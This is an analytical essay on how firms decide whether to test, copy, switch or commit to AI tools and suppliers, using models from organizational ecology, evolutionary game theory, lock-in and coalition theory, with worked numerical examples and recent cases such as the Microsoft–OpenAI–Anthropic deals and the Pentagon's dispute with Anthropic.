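Critics have objected that the idea of dynamic capability can be circular. If the only evidence of a firm's capability is that it survived a change, the capability can't explain the survival. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the capability beforehand, such as by timing how long a firm takes to test and install a new model, and then checking whether faster firms do better. Eisenhardt and Martin objected that many of these capabilities follow well-known good practice. Rivals can acquire them too, so they may help a firm keep up without putting it ahead.

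Winter pointed out that a capability costs money to maintain, and that a firm may do better to improvise when a problem arises. The choice depends on how often the firm has to change. Suppose a company needs 320 hours of engineering to replace a model. Keeping a test suite and a trained team ready would take 300 hours a year and cut each replacement to 120 hours. Overall, this would add 100 hours of work a year if the company replaced the model once a year, but save 100 hours if it did so twice.

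A company that improvises also has less reason to follow every new leading tool. By the break-even rule, a switch that takes 320 hours requires a much larger gap between tools than one that takes 120. Firms should therefore decide on a capability and a switching policy together. If they build the capability first and look for uses later, they may switch too often.

### Are AI users adapting or being replaced?

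There is little evidence on this. The closest findings are about firms that adopted or changed AI systems and stayed in business, so they show the downsides of changing but not how many firms fail because of it.

McElheran and colleagues found a J-curve among manufacturers that adopted AI, and it was worst in older firms. This result is the closest match to ecology's prediction, and it looks very much like a process effect. But those manufacturers adopted AI before chat assistants existed, and a fall in productivity doesn't mean that a firm failed.

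VentureBeat's survey on replacing models is more recent, but it doesn't cover companies that closed or the small new firms, built around AI, that may have taken their customers.

To settle the question, researchers would have to follow every firm in an industry, as Amburgey and colleagues did with newspapers, and record when each one was founded, rebuilt its work around AI or closed. They could then calculate how much of the rise in AI use among translation agencies came from each source. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so even a perfect data set would contain few firms that had changed and then had time to recover.

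### When a specialist does better

If changing is slow and risky, a firm's original choice of position matters more. Hannan and Freeman addressed this problem in 1977 using work by the biologist Richard Levins. According to the encyclopedia article *Organizational ecology*, a specialist makes the most of one kind of environment and accepts the risk that it will change. A generalist does less well in any one environment but is safer across several.

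In 1983, Freeman and Hannan refined the obvious conclusion that specialists suit stable conditions and generalists suit changing ones. They separated two features of change, variability and grain. Variability is how far conditions depart from their average. Grain is how long conditions last before they change, which is a short time in a fine-grained environment and a long time in a coarse-grained one.

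Suppose a specialist earns a profit of 6 units a week in good spells and loses 3 a week in bad ones, while a generalist always earns 1. Each keeps a reserve of up to 20 units and pays the rest to its owners. If good and bad spells alternate every four weeks, the specialist enters a bad spell with 20 units, leaves it with 8, and refills the reserve in two weeks. It averages 1.5 units a week, 50% more than the generalist. If spells last 26 weeks, the specialist runs out of money in the seventh week of the first bad one.

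With milder swings, the specialist might earn 3 in good spells and break even in bad ones. Its average is still 1.5, but it now survives no matter how long the spells last. Singh and Lumsden set out the resulting predictions, which apply when typical swings are large compared with what an organization can tolerate.

| Variability | Grain | Niche-width theory favours | The usual view favours |
|---|---|---|---|
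| Low | Fine | Specialist | Specialist |
| Low | Coarse | Specialist | Specialist |
| High | Fine | Specialist | Generalist |
| High | Coarse | Generalist | Generalist |

The theory differs from the usual view only when conditions vary a lot but each period is short. A specialist can then survive the bad periods, while a generalist spends resources on protection it doesn't need.

Freeman and Hannan tested this on restaurants in 18 Californian cities. They counted a restaurant as a specialist if it had a short menu built around one kind of food. They measured variability and grain from the pattern of demand over the year, then compared how often specialists and generalists closed.

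Singh and Lumsden judge that the results agree with the theory, but they want tests in other industries. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, reports strong support in coarse-grained conditions but only weak support in fine-grained ones. The theory's most distinctive prediction therefore has the weaker evidence. Restaurants also differ from software users in many ways, so the study is more useful for checking the reasoning than for estimating numbers.

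Most changes in the ranking of AI tools look fine-grained and mild, since each lead is short and small. A firm rarely loses money by using the second-best supplier while another leads, so specializing in one supplier is reasonable. But a firm may run out of reserves during a long and severe change, such as when a supplier withdraws a model the firm has built its product on, or a new kind of tool makes the firm's service obsolete.

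Competition also affects which strategy is safer. Singh and Lumsden describe Glenn Carroll's theory that a few large generalists take over the centre of a market and leave room for specialists at the edges. A small firm that reviews only shipping contracts may survive alongside a large company selling general legal AI, because the large company is focused on bigger markets. Dobrev, Kim and Hannan (2001) studied European carmakers in *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning* and argued that being a generalist spreads risk and brings economies of scale, but exposes a firm to intense competition.

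A firm can be a generalist overall while its parts specialize. The ecologist Herriott objected that, when conditions vary a lot and each set of conditions lasts a long time, Levins's theory predicts a mixed population of different specialists. Freeman and Hannan replied that restaurants are too simple to contain such a mixture, although a multinational conglomerate might. A company with several departments could create one by committing each department to a different AI tool. Each department would build deep skill, and the company would still have a working alternative if one tool failed.

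### How hedging affects growth

Hedging means spreading resources over options that do badly at different times. It can raise long-run growth even when no option is better than the others.

Suppose a tool multiplies a firm's resources by 3 in good years and by 0.5 in bad years, which are equally common. Over one good and one bad year, the firm's resources grow by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or √1.5 ≈ 1.22 a year. A second tool multiplies resources by 0.5 in the first tool's good years and by 3 in its bad years. A firm that splits its resources evenly between the two tools at the start of each year grows by a factor of (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 every year.

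After ten years, five good and five bad, the committed firm has 7.6 times what it started with, and the firm that splits has 269 times. In any single year, committing also multiplies what a firm has by 1.75 on average. If the good years come at random, the average for many committed firms after ten years is therefore 269 times as well, because a few lucky ones become enormous. About one in six committed firms does better than the firm that splits. Splitting gives up the chance of an extraordinary result in return for a much better typical one.

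This argument depends on compounding. The firm must reinvest all its gains, so that one bad year halves whatever the good years have built up. If an AI tool saves an accountant three hours in a good week and half an hour in a bad one, those hours add up rather than compound. Splitting the work between two such tools would make the weeks more even but would not save more time on average.

The tools must also have different luck. If good and bad years are equally likely, the typical growth rate falls as the tools' results become more alike:

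| Luck of the two tools | Growth factor per year when the firm splits evenly |
|---|---|
| Always opposite | 1.75 |
| Independent | 1.46 |
| Always the same | 1.22 |

AI tools tend to improve together, and a new law or a slump in demand for AI services would affect users of all of them. A second tool offers little protection against these risks. It protects better against events that affect a single supplier, such as an outage or the withdrawal of a model.

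Splitting once isn't enough, either. If the firm divides its resources evenly at the start and never moves them again, each half grows by a factor of 1.5 every two years, the same as under a full commitment. The gain comes from restoring the even split each year, which means moving about 36% of all resources from the tool that has just done well to the one that has just done badly. The example assumes that nothing is lost in the move. If half of what the firm moves is lost, the annual growth factor falls from 1.75 to 1.33. If the loss is above about 59%, committing fully to one tool does better.

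The example also ignores tool-specific skill. A firm that uses two tools gets less practice with each. If the lost practice lowers the firm's year-end resources by more than 30% each year, the advantage of splitting disappears.

Most of these effects shrink when the swings are small. Suppose each tool multiplies a firm's resources by 1.10 in good years and 1.05 in bad ones, and one tool's good years are again the other's bad years. Committing to one tool gives a yearly growth factor of 1.0747, and splitting between them gives 1.0750. For a firm with $1 million, the difference is about $290 a year, which would hardly pay for a second set of licences.

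A rare disaster is a better reason to hedge, and it doesn't require an even split. Suppose a firm that relies on one supplier grows by 10% in most years, but each year there is a 5% chance that the supplier withdraws the model and the firm loses half its resources. Its long-run growth is about 5.7% a year. If a tested backup would limit the loss to a tenth of the firm's resources, growth before paying for the backup would be 8.9%, so the firm could spend up to about 2.9% of its resources a year on it. Many firms that pay for several models already give nearly all their work to one of them, and this is one reason to do so.

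## Testing tools yourself or copying others

A translator who hears that a colleague has switched to a new AI assistant can switch too, and save the afternoon it would take to compare the tools properly. This works only if someone has compared them recently enough for the result to still hold. If every translator copies, they may all be relying on a test someone did two years ago.

Evolutionary game theory deals with choices of this kind. Biologists first applied it to animals, but it also suits people who imitate one another, because they notice who is doing well even if they never work out the best strategy. The replicator equation is the simplest description of how better-paid strategies spread:

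growth of *x* = *x* · (*π* − *π̄*)

Here *x* is the share of the population that uses a strategy, *π* (pi) is the strategy's payoff, and *π̄* is the population's average payoff. A mix of strategies is stable if they all have the same payoff and if, after a small disturbance, the differences in payoff return the shares to their previous values.

### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Rogers asked whether a species must be better off if its members can learn from one another. Rogers imagined an animal that could either learn for itself which behaviour suited its surroundings or copy a member of the previous generation.

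The same model fits AI users. In each period a share *x* of them test the tools. Testing lowers a user's payoff by *c* = 3 units but always reveals the best tool, which adds *b* = 10, so testers end up with 7 whatever anyone else does. The rest copy what a randomly chosen person used in the last period, and copying subtracts nothing. Between periods the best tool changes with probability *h*, and the old one then adds nothing.

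In this model, *h* is the rate at which copied knowledge goes out of date. This usually happens because one tool overtakes another, but it can also happen because a supplier withdraws a tool. The rate is also higher for older advice. If the best supplier changes about every 17 weeks, a choice copied from last week has a 6% chance of being out of date, and one copied from last quarter has about a 55% chance.

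Let *q* be the chance that a copier is right. The person they copied was either a tester, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability *q*. In both cases the best tool must also have stayed the same since then, so

*q* = (1 − *h*) · [*x* + (1 − *x*) · *q*]

and therefore

*q* = (1 − *h*) · *x* / [1 − (1 − *h*) · (1 − *x*)]

With *h* at 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

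| Share who test | Chance that a copier is right | Copier's payoff | Tester's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | – | 7 | 7.0 |
| 53% | 83% | 8.3 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 26% | 70% | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 47% | 4.7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.8 | 7 | 0.9 |

While most people test, copiers do better, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, their information gets older and their payoff falls. The mix is stable when copiers also earn 7, which happens when the share of testers is

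*x* = (*b* − *c*) · *h* / [*c* · (1 − *h*)]

That is about 26% at *h* = 0.1, 58% at *h* = 0.2 and 100% at *h* = 0.3.

Paradoxically, the average payoff is 7 in all three cases, the same as if everyone tested and copying were impossible, so being able to copy makes nobody better off. Slower change doesn't raise the average either, because fewer people then test. Rogers showed that the same result holds for any formula in which testers earn a fixed amount and copiers earn more than that when they are rare and less when they are common.

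The users would earn the most on average, about 7.6, if 53% of them tested. But testers would then earn 7 and copiers 8.3, so testers would start copying and the extra payoff would disappear.

If a test reduced a user's payoff by 1 unit instead of 3, everyone would test at *h* = 0.1 and the average payoff would rise to 9. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* cites the more general result that copying raises the average payoff only if it makes people's own learning easier or more accurate. In the model, free trials therefore help users as a group, but another forum for swapping recommendations doesn't.

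### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers pointed out that the model leaves out several things that might make copying useful. In the model, people are no more likely to copy someone successful than anyone else, nobody improves on what they copy, and nobody decides whether to copy by judging how good the available information is.

*Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed a rule that adds this last kind of judgment. A critical copier copies first and tests only if the copied choice turns out badly. Suppose everyone in the example does this and loses nothing by checking a copied tool. The copied choice is still right 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time the user loses 3 by testing. Everyone ends up with the right tool and earns 9.7 on average.

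If each check lowers the payoff by 1 unit, critical copiers earn 8.7 and someone who copies without checking earns 9, so some users stop checking. Errors then become more common until both groups earn about 8.6, still well above 7.

Checking a tool takes little effort in this model because the wrong tool yields nothing, which is easy to notice. The second-best AI tool usually yields only slightly less than the best one, and an office might need hundreds of jobs to notice the difference. Critical copying is therefore much better at helping users avoid a bad tool than at helping them find the best one.

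People may also copy from AI, for example by asking a chatbot which tool to use. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a simulated population of 1,000 people. After every period, the AI matched the population's average knowledge, and anyone could learn from it without penalty. In the long run, about 58% of people knew the right behaviour, the same as without the AI. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better on their own made them rely on it less, but did not change the population's average knowledge.

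Critical copying from the AI did raise the average, though less when the world changed very fast. Collins and colleagues then assumed that each use of the AI made a person 10% less likely to succeed when learning alone. This lowered the average below that of ordinary critical copying. When people could also copy one another, though this carried a higher penalty, they gradually turned away from the AI and kept their knowledge high.

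### A tournament of copiers

Rogers's copiers follow a crude rule, copying a person at random without checking how old the information is. Rendell (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, reports on a tournament held to find better rules, with a prize of €10,000. The 104 entries were programs that played a bandit with 100 arms, whose payoffs changed at random times. In each round a simulated agent could try an unfamiliar arm, observe an arm that another agent was playing, or play an arm it already knew. Only playing a known arm earned anything. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which usually followed the same rule, so good rules spread.

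The best entries in the tournament learned almost entirely by observing others. Observing took as much time as trying an arm, and 53% of observations in the first stage revealed nothing new. Observing still won because agents played the best arm they knew, so observers saw arms that someone had already selected, while a trial revealed an arm at random. When the organizers removed this selection, observing did badly.

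The winning entry, *discountmachine*, also took account of the age of its information. If an arm paid *w* when the agent learned about it *i* rounds ago, the average arm pays *m*, and payoffs change with an estimated probability *p* per round, the entry expected the arm to pay

*w* · (1 − *p*)^*i* + *m* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*]

Suppose a colleague said six months ago that a tool saved 10 hours a month. If a typical tool saves 4 hours a month and the chance of a change is 10% a month, the user should now expect the tool to save about 7.2 hours a month. A tool that someone reported last week as saving 8 hours a month would probably save more.

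Successful entries spent little time learning and did most of it just after payoffs dropped. An AI user could do the same by ignoring other people's tools while work goes well and asking about them when results get worse.

The conflict between individual and group remains, however, because the rules that won the tournament tended to produce low payoffs when everyone in a population used them. These rules relied on others to discover new arms, or on their own copying mistakes, which sometimes introduced an arm nobody was playing. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, found that copying had one benefit for the group. Populations that copied more played fewer arms, but they knew about more of them and remembered them for longer, so they had alternatives ready when payoffs changed.

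Copying probably has less of an advantage with AI tools. A tester in the tournament got a random arm, but someone testing AI tools can start with the top three on a public benchmark and so get much of the benefit of other people's selection.

### Do people copy this way?

Programmers often copy the leader when they can see who is winning. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that at least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of contest entries, and that half of all entries were almost identical to the current leader's. Contestants all worked on the same problem and could see one another's scores, but someone choosing an AI tool rarely knows how well it works for other people, let alone on the same job.

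In laboratory experiments, people tend to copy others less than would maximize their payoff. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* cites several research groups that found this. In a quiz described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 68 of 225 participants never copied anyone, and only 19 copied on more than half of the questions. Yet where participants could see signs of others' success or prestige, those who copied more scored higher.

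These experiments suggest that too many people test for themselves, the opposite of what happens in Rogers's model when *x* is low. But people have much more reason to copy at work, because testing an AI tool can take half a day, while thinking about a quiz question takes seconds.

### When AI use weakens unaided skill

Imitation can also decide whether people use AI at all. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model workers who do a task either alone or with AI. In a simple case, working alone pays *s*, the worker's own skill on a scale from 0 to 1. Working with AI pays

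*a* − *k* · *y*

where *a* is the basic benefit of AI, *y* is the share of workers who use it, and *k* measures how much their work loses in value as more people produce similar things. Skill grows at the rate *ε* · (1 − *s*) while a person works alone and shrinks at the rate *ε* · *s* while they use AI.

From time to time each worker compares payoffs with a randomly chosen colleague and adopts the colleague's way of working with probability

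1 / (1 + e^(−*β* · *D*))

where *D* is the colleague's payoff minus the worker's own, and *β* is how strongly workers respond to the difference. Workers also occasionally change at random.

If people switch back and forth often, everyone's skill stays close to the average, which settles at 1 − *y*. The advantage of using AI is then *a* − 1 + (1 − *k*) · *y*. With *a* at 0.6 and *k* at 0.25, the advantage is −0.4 when nobody uses AI and +0.35 when everyone does. AI use shrinks if it starts below about 53% and grows if it starts above that, so two populations with the same technology can end up with very different levels of AI use.

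Widespread use is also hard to reverse. In this version, a population that hardly uses AI tips into widespread use when *a* reaches about 0.93, but it returns to working alone only if *a* falls to about 0.33.

The result changes if people keep to one way of working for a long time, because those who work alone stay skilled even when most others don't. Suppose skills adjust about as fast as people change how they work. When nearly everyone uses AI, the few who work alone have an average skill of about 0.5. At *a* = 0.6 they earn more than AI users, who get 0.35, so widespread AI use is no longer stable. Both states are possible only when *a* is between about 0.79 and 0.96. The drawback is more unequal skill, and if people switch even less often, the population splits into experts and people who depend on AI.

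Some evidence supports the parts of this model. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI improved people's short stories but made them more alike, and others in which AI help with mathematics and reading could reduce later performance without it. These are short-term effects, and nobody has observed the predicted tipping points in a real population. Frigerio and colleagues propose measuring people's skill without AI and tracking how long they stick with it, since the skill gap should widen as habits last longer.

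The model treats AI as a single technology that never improves, so it concerns dependence on AI in general rather than on one supplier. Unaided skill still matters when choosing among tools, because users can fall back on it when a supplier withdraws a tool. It probably also helps them judge how good a new tool's work is.

### Help with the work, or a replacement for it

How people use AI may matter as much as how many use it. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work, from people who use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

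In their model everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. If that person's skill is *z*, a learner's skill averages

*z* − *α* + 0.58 · *β*

where *α* is the typical loss in copying and *β* (a different quantity from the one above) is how widely results vary. Most learners fall short of the person they copy, but a few do better, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. AI reduces both the loss and the variation, and substitution reduces them more.

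In one of their comparisons, complementary use cuts *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, while substitution halves both. If *α* is 4 and *β* is 1 without AI, a group of 1,000 learners would get the following results on average.

| Skill compared with the person they copied | No AI | AI as complement | AI as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learner | −3.4 | −2.7 | −1.7 |
| Best of 1,000 learners | +3.5 | +3.9 | +1.7 |

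Using AI as a substitute gives the average learner the best result, so people who compare themselves with others will adopt it. But the group's best skill then rises by only 1.7 per generation instead of 3.9. In the simulations, groups that used AI as a complement started behind the substituting groups and overtook them after 18 generations.

When anyone could imitate anyone else, the replicator equation always led to a population of substituters. Complementary use could win only if people mostly imitated members of their own group, because this gave groups that had kept their variety time to pull ahead. In one simulation, complementary use won with 85% of contacts inside the group, but in another set of simulations it needed more than about 90%.

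Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong quantitative support. It also assumes that progress comes from rare, exceptional learners, which is more plausible for design or research than for processing invoices. If AI improves faster than the best human learners, substitution could do little long-run harm.

### Tools that pay off only if enough people adopt them

Some tools yield most of their benefit only when a whole organization changes how it works. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) gives the example of AI scribes, which write up a doctor's consultations. A single doctor can use one to save time on notes. But a clinic can use the saved time to see more patients only if enough doctors change their schedules that the booking system and support staff change too.

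Doctors in the model can reject a tool, adopt it partially, or adopt it genuinely, which includes changing how they work. The replicator equation determines which choice spreads. Suppose rejection yields 0 units and partial adoption yields a net gain of 2, from a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1. Genuine adoption brings a private benefit of 2 but a loss of 5 from disruption, which leaves the doctor 3 units worse off. Once enough doctors have adopted, each genuine adopter also gets 8 units from the reorganized clinic, for a net gain of 5.

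Ercole measures effective adoption as the share of genuine adopters plus a fraction of the share of partial adopters. If that fraction is 0.2 and the clinic reorganizes when effective adoption reaches 0.6, at least half the doctors must adopt genuinely, with the rest adopting partially, for the clinic to reorganize. Below that level, genuine adopters benefit less than partial ones and switch to partial adoption, while above it everyone ends up adopting genuinely. Official adoption is 100% in both outcomes, so a hospital that only counts users can't tell them apart.

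So it matters which doctors adopt first. Suppose a hospital has 200 doctors in 20 clinics of ten, and 60 of the doctors are willing to change. If they are spread evenly, each clinic has three willing doctors and none of the clinics reorganizes. If the hospital instead fills six clinics with them, all six reorganize.

In the model, the cost of disruption falls for as long as a clinic stays above the threshold, and doesn't rise again if the clinic slips back. At 5% a month, six months above the threshold would cut it from 5 to 3.7, so even an attempt that later failed would make the next one easier. But doctors in the model also learn whether managers keep their promises. If managers said that doctors would share the saved time and then filled it with extra patients, fewer doctors will cooperate next time.

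The assumption that costs never rise again seems too hopeful, since a clinic that restores its old booking system would have to change it again. The assumption that partial adopters get nothing from the reorganized clinic matters more. If they received the same 8 units, they would earn 10, while a genuine adopter would earn 5. Full adoption would then be unstable, and the hospital would have to require it or pay for it.

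Ercole has not yet estimated the model's quantities from data. Shallow use of health software is well documented, but the reason could also be that deeper changes aren't worth the trouble. The model's more distinctive prediction is that the tools with the greatest potential for the whole system will have the shallowest adoption. Researchers could test this by comparing many tools.

### Firms that plan as well as imitate

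The people in these models only react to what others earned, but managers can plan ahead, so a firm can avoid Rogers's paradox among its own employees. The firm receives everyone's payoff, so it can benefit from testers even though they earn less than copiers. It can also tell employees whom to copy. With *h* at 0.1, if one person in a company of 100 tests and the others adopt that person's choice a period later, the company averages about 9 units per person instead of 7. A hospital can likewise move a whole clinic past Ercole's threshold at once, provided its managers are right about the benefit.

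Planning doesn't solve the problem between firms and may make it worse. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which rational people explore less because they expect to learn from others, so the group explores too little. In several experiments, people explored less in groups than when working alone, but the overall evidence is mixed.

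Testing can stay worthwhile if other people pay for the results. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents a model in which people benefit from having an audience as well as from being right, which gives them a reason to find independent information. In the example with *h* at 0.1, a copier with access to a tester's latest result earns 9, so that access is worth up to 2 units more than running one's own test. Thirty customers paying 0.1 each would cover the cost of the test. Consultants and benchmarking companies can make a living by selling results, though their tests may not match a customer's work.

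Firms also have more trouble than Rogers's copiers working out what to copy. A company that sees a rival prosper with an AI tool can't easily tell whether the tool or the rival's staff made the difference. Workers in Frigerio and colleagues' model get this wrong when they copy a skilled coworker who doesn't use AI, and then earn less because they lack the coworker's skill.

A direct test of Rogers's paradox would compare firms that run their own trials with similar firms that copy others. If the shares of testers and copiers were stable, the two groups would earn about the same. That would not mean that trials are a waste of money, because the copiers' profits would fall if the other firms stopped testing.

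## Choosing partners and coalitions when the leader may change

A company that picks an off-the-shelf chat assistant gets the same product whether it stays for a week or ten years. But a partner, such as a software firm that will build a claims system around the company's records, also has a choice. It can turn the company down or leave later, and it bases how much it invests in the relationship on how long it expects the company to stay.

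### How long the partner expects you to stay

Suppose a partner earns *v* per period from joint work until the customer leaves, which happens with probability *h* per period. The work lasts 1/*h* periods on average, so the partner will invest up to *v*/*h* in it, ignoring interest. Cutting *h* from 0.25 to 0.05 raises that limit from 4*v* to 20*v*.

So far, *h* has been the rate at which the leading tool loses its lead. It is also the chance that a customer who always follows the leader will leave. A customer who ignores small reversals has a lower *h* than the market.

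Say the software firm earns $2,000 a month from an insurer and could spend $25,000 on a link to the insurer's claims records. The firm needs 12.5 months to earn that back, so it will build the link only if *h* is below 0.08 a month. An insurer that changes partners whenever the leading AI company changes, about every four months, has an *h* of 0.25 and won't get the link, even if both sides would gain from it.

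Staying also costs an insurer money. As in the break-even rule, it loses an average of *g*/2 a month if it never switches. If the gap *g* is $1,500 a month, staying makes sense only if the link is worth more to the insurer than $750 a month minus whatever it saves by not switching.

The partner also has to allow for events outside the customer's control, such as a takeover or a new law. If these add a 5% chance each month that the work ends, a customer with an *h* of 0.05 will last about 10 months on average instead of 20, and the partner's limit falls by about half.

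### Promises that are costly to break

An insurer can't lower the partner's estimate of *h* just by announcing that it plans to stay, since an insurer that meant to leave would announce the same thing. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom, as long as others can see that they have done so. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts, because it could break its promises without penalty.

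The insurer can get the same result by agreeing to an exit fee. If it leaves, it pays whatever part of the $25,000 the software firm hasn't yet earned back. The fee falls by $2,000 a month and reaches zero after about a year. The firm can then build the link even for a customer with an *h* of 0.25. When the leader may change, an exit fee is better for the insurer than a promise never to leave, because the insurer can still switch if a rival's lead is worth more than the fee.

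### Lock-in and bargaining power

Commitment weakens the insurer's position the next time it negotiates a price. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe a common pattern in markets with switching costs: suppliers offer new customers a bargain, then charge them more once they are tied in. If moving would cost the insurer $30,000, its supplier can add nearly that much in total to future bills before leaving becomes cheaper. The insurer is best placed to ask for a price cap before signing, while other suppliers are still competing for the contract. That competition may lower the initial price enough to offset much of what customers later overpay, so lock-in doesn't always leave them worse off on price. But the early discount doesn't help them if the supplier's product falls behind.

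The software firm has the opposite worry, that once it has spent $25,000 on a link no other customer can use, the insurer could demand a discount by threatening to leave.

A whole market can lock in as well. Arthur (1989) modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose half of all users get 10 units of value from technology A and 8 from B, the other half get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value. Users arrive in random order. At first everyone picks the technology that suits them. But once one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, even users who would otherwise prefer its rival choose the leader, and the rival never gains another user. Lock-in takes about 440 users on average in this example, and chance decides which technology wins. The winner may have less long-run potential, because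 early users consider only what they get on the day they choose.

AI models don't seem to have locked in this way, since their ranking keeps reversing. Lock-in is more likely in the staff, software and contracts that build up around one supplier.

### Leaving for bad conduct

A customer who can leave has some protection against a partner who stops making an effort. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) studied whether the threat of leaving is enough on its own to sustain cooperation. In its simulations, 400 individuals play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. After each round either player can leave, and anyone without a partner is randomly matched with a new one whose past they don't know. New players replace those who die, and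 usually copy strategies that are earning well.

The outcome depended on players' average lifetime. With five rounds, cooperation almost disappeared. With 50, every population ended up with a lot of cooperation, whatever strategy it started with. With 20, populations could end up in either state and sometimes moved between them.

Cooperation depended mainly on players who always cooperated, stayed with partners who did the same and left those who defected. Leaving punishes defectors because cooperators mostly stay in their pairs, so a defector looking for a new partner is less likely to find a cooperator. By the paper's formulas, if lifetimes average 20 rounds and hardly anyone picks a strategy at random, both players cooperate in 86% of pairs, but only 61% of the players looking for a partner are cooperators.

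Izquierdo and colleagues note that cooperation can't survive if nobody can leave, or if players leave regardless of what their partner did. A company that drops its supplier whenever a rival tops the rankings comes close to the second case, since the supplier loses the account however well it has behaved. The model supports a conditional commitment, in which the company stays through small changes in the ranking but leaves if the supplier treats it badly.

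Delays in finding a new partner don't weaken the result, because defectors change partners more often and so lose more time. But the result depends on players using simple strategies. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that if players live long enough and can follow rules of any complexity, some sequence of new strategies can always break up an established mix. Unlike the players, real companies can check a partner's reputation, so bad conduct probably does more harm to the company responsible.

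### Stable coalitions

With three or more partners, some of them can leave together. A coalition is stable if no member or group of members could gain by leaving. In game theory, the core is the set of ways to divide the earnings that keep the coalition stable. *Alliance Formation in Standard Setting* (Coenen and Gröndahl, 2006) applies this idea to alliances that develop technical standards.

Suppose a model maker, a cloud company and a software firm earn nothing alone but can earn the following amounts together.

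| Who works together | At first | After the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker and cloud company | 60 | 80 |
| Model maker and software firm | 50 | 70 |
| Cloud company and software firm | 40 | 40 |
| All three | 90 | 100 |

At first they divide the 90 units into 40 for the model maker, 30 for the cloud company and 20 for the software firm. Every pair gets at least 10 units more than it could earn on its own, so the coalition is stable.

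Then the model improves. If the contract keeps the old proportions, the model maker and the cloud company together get about 78 of the 100 units. They could earn 80 without the software firm, so they leave. A new division of 55, 28 and 17 would keep all three together. A coalition whose members improve at different rates therefore needs a way to change the shares.

Sometimes no division satisfies every pair. If the model maker and the cloud company could earn 95 as a pair, the three pairs' earnings would add up to 205. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the coalition would need at least half that total, 102.5 units, to give every pair as much as it could earn on its own, and it has only 100.

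A coalition can also break up because a member falls behind. Suppose a rival overtakes the model maker, and the cloud company and the software firm could keep 60 units between them by working with the rival. They would then gain by leaving, since the original division gives them only 50 units.

*Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues, 1995) tries to predict real alliances. In its theory, a company prefers a large alliance but dislikes sharing it with rivals, especially close ones. Its test is easier to pass, because it requires only that no single company gains by changing sides. The paper applies this test to nine computer companies that in 1988 had joined one of two alliances backing rival standards for the Unix operating system. Nine companies can divide into two camps in 256 ways, including the one where all nine join the same camp. One of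 the divisions that passed the test put nearly all the companies on the side they had actually chosen.

This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the researchers already knew the outcome. The theory is also limited to who joins which side and doesn't cover how long the sides last. The two Unix alliances merged in 1994, by which time both faced competition from Microsoft's Windows NT.

### Microsoft and Apple add suppliers

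In September 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that customers could use Anthropic's Claude for some work in its Copilot office assistant. A month later, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms under which Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI and keep rights to its technology until 2032, and OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal as OpenAI's supplier of computing power, and both companies gained more freedom to work with others. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

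These terms make it easier for either company to add partners but keep it expensive to leave altogether. If they split, OpenAI would still have to make the cloud purchases, and Microsoft would still own a large share of a company it had stopped helping. Each can therefore expect the other to stay for years, even while each works with the other's competitors.

Apple added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Siri assistant in 2024. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini. Apple could replace either supplier without asking its customers to change phones or assistants, although its engineers would have to redo much of their work. A supplier that lost Apple would lose a route to all those customers, so Apple could bargain from a strong position without having the best model. Smaller firms have much less to offer a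 supplier, so they can't expect similar terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A user may also have to leave a supplier because of someone else's dispute. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

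Two courts then reached different conclusions about two related measures. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her order lets the Pentagon stop using Claude but does not let it bar military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

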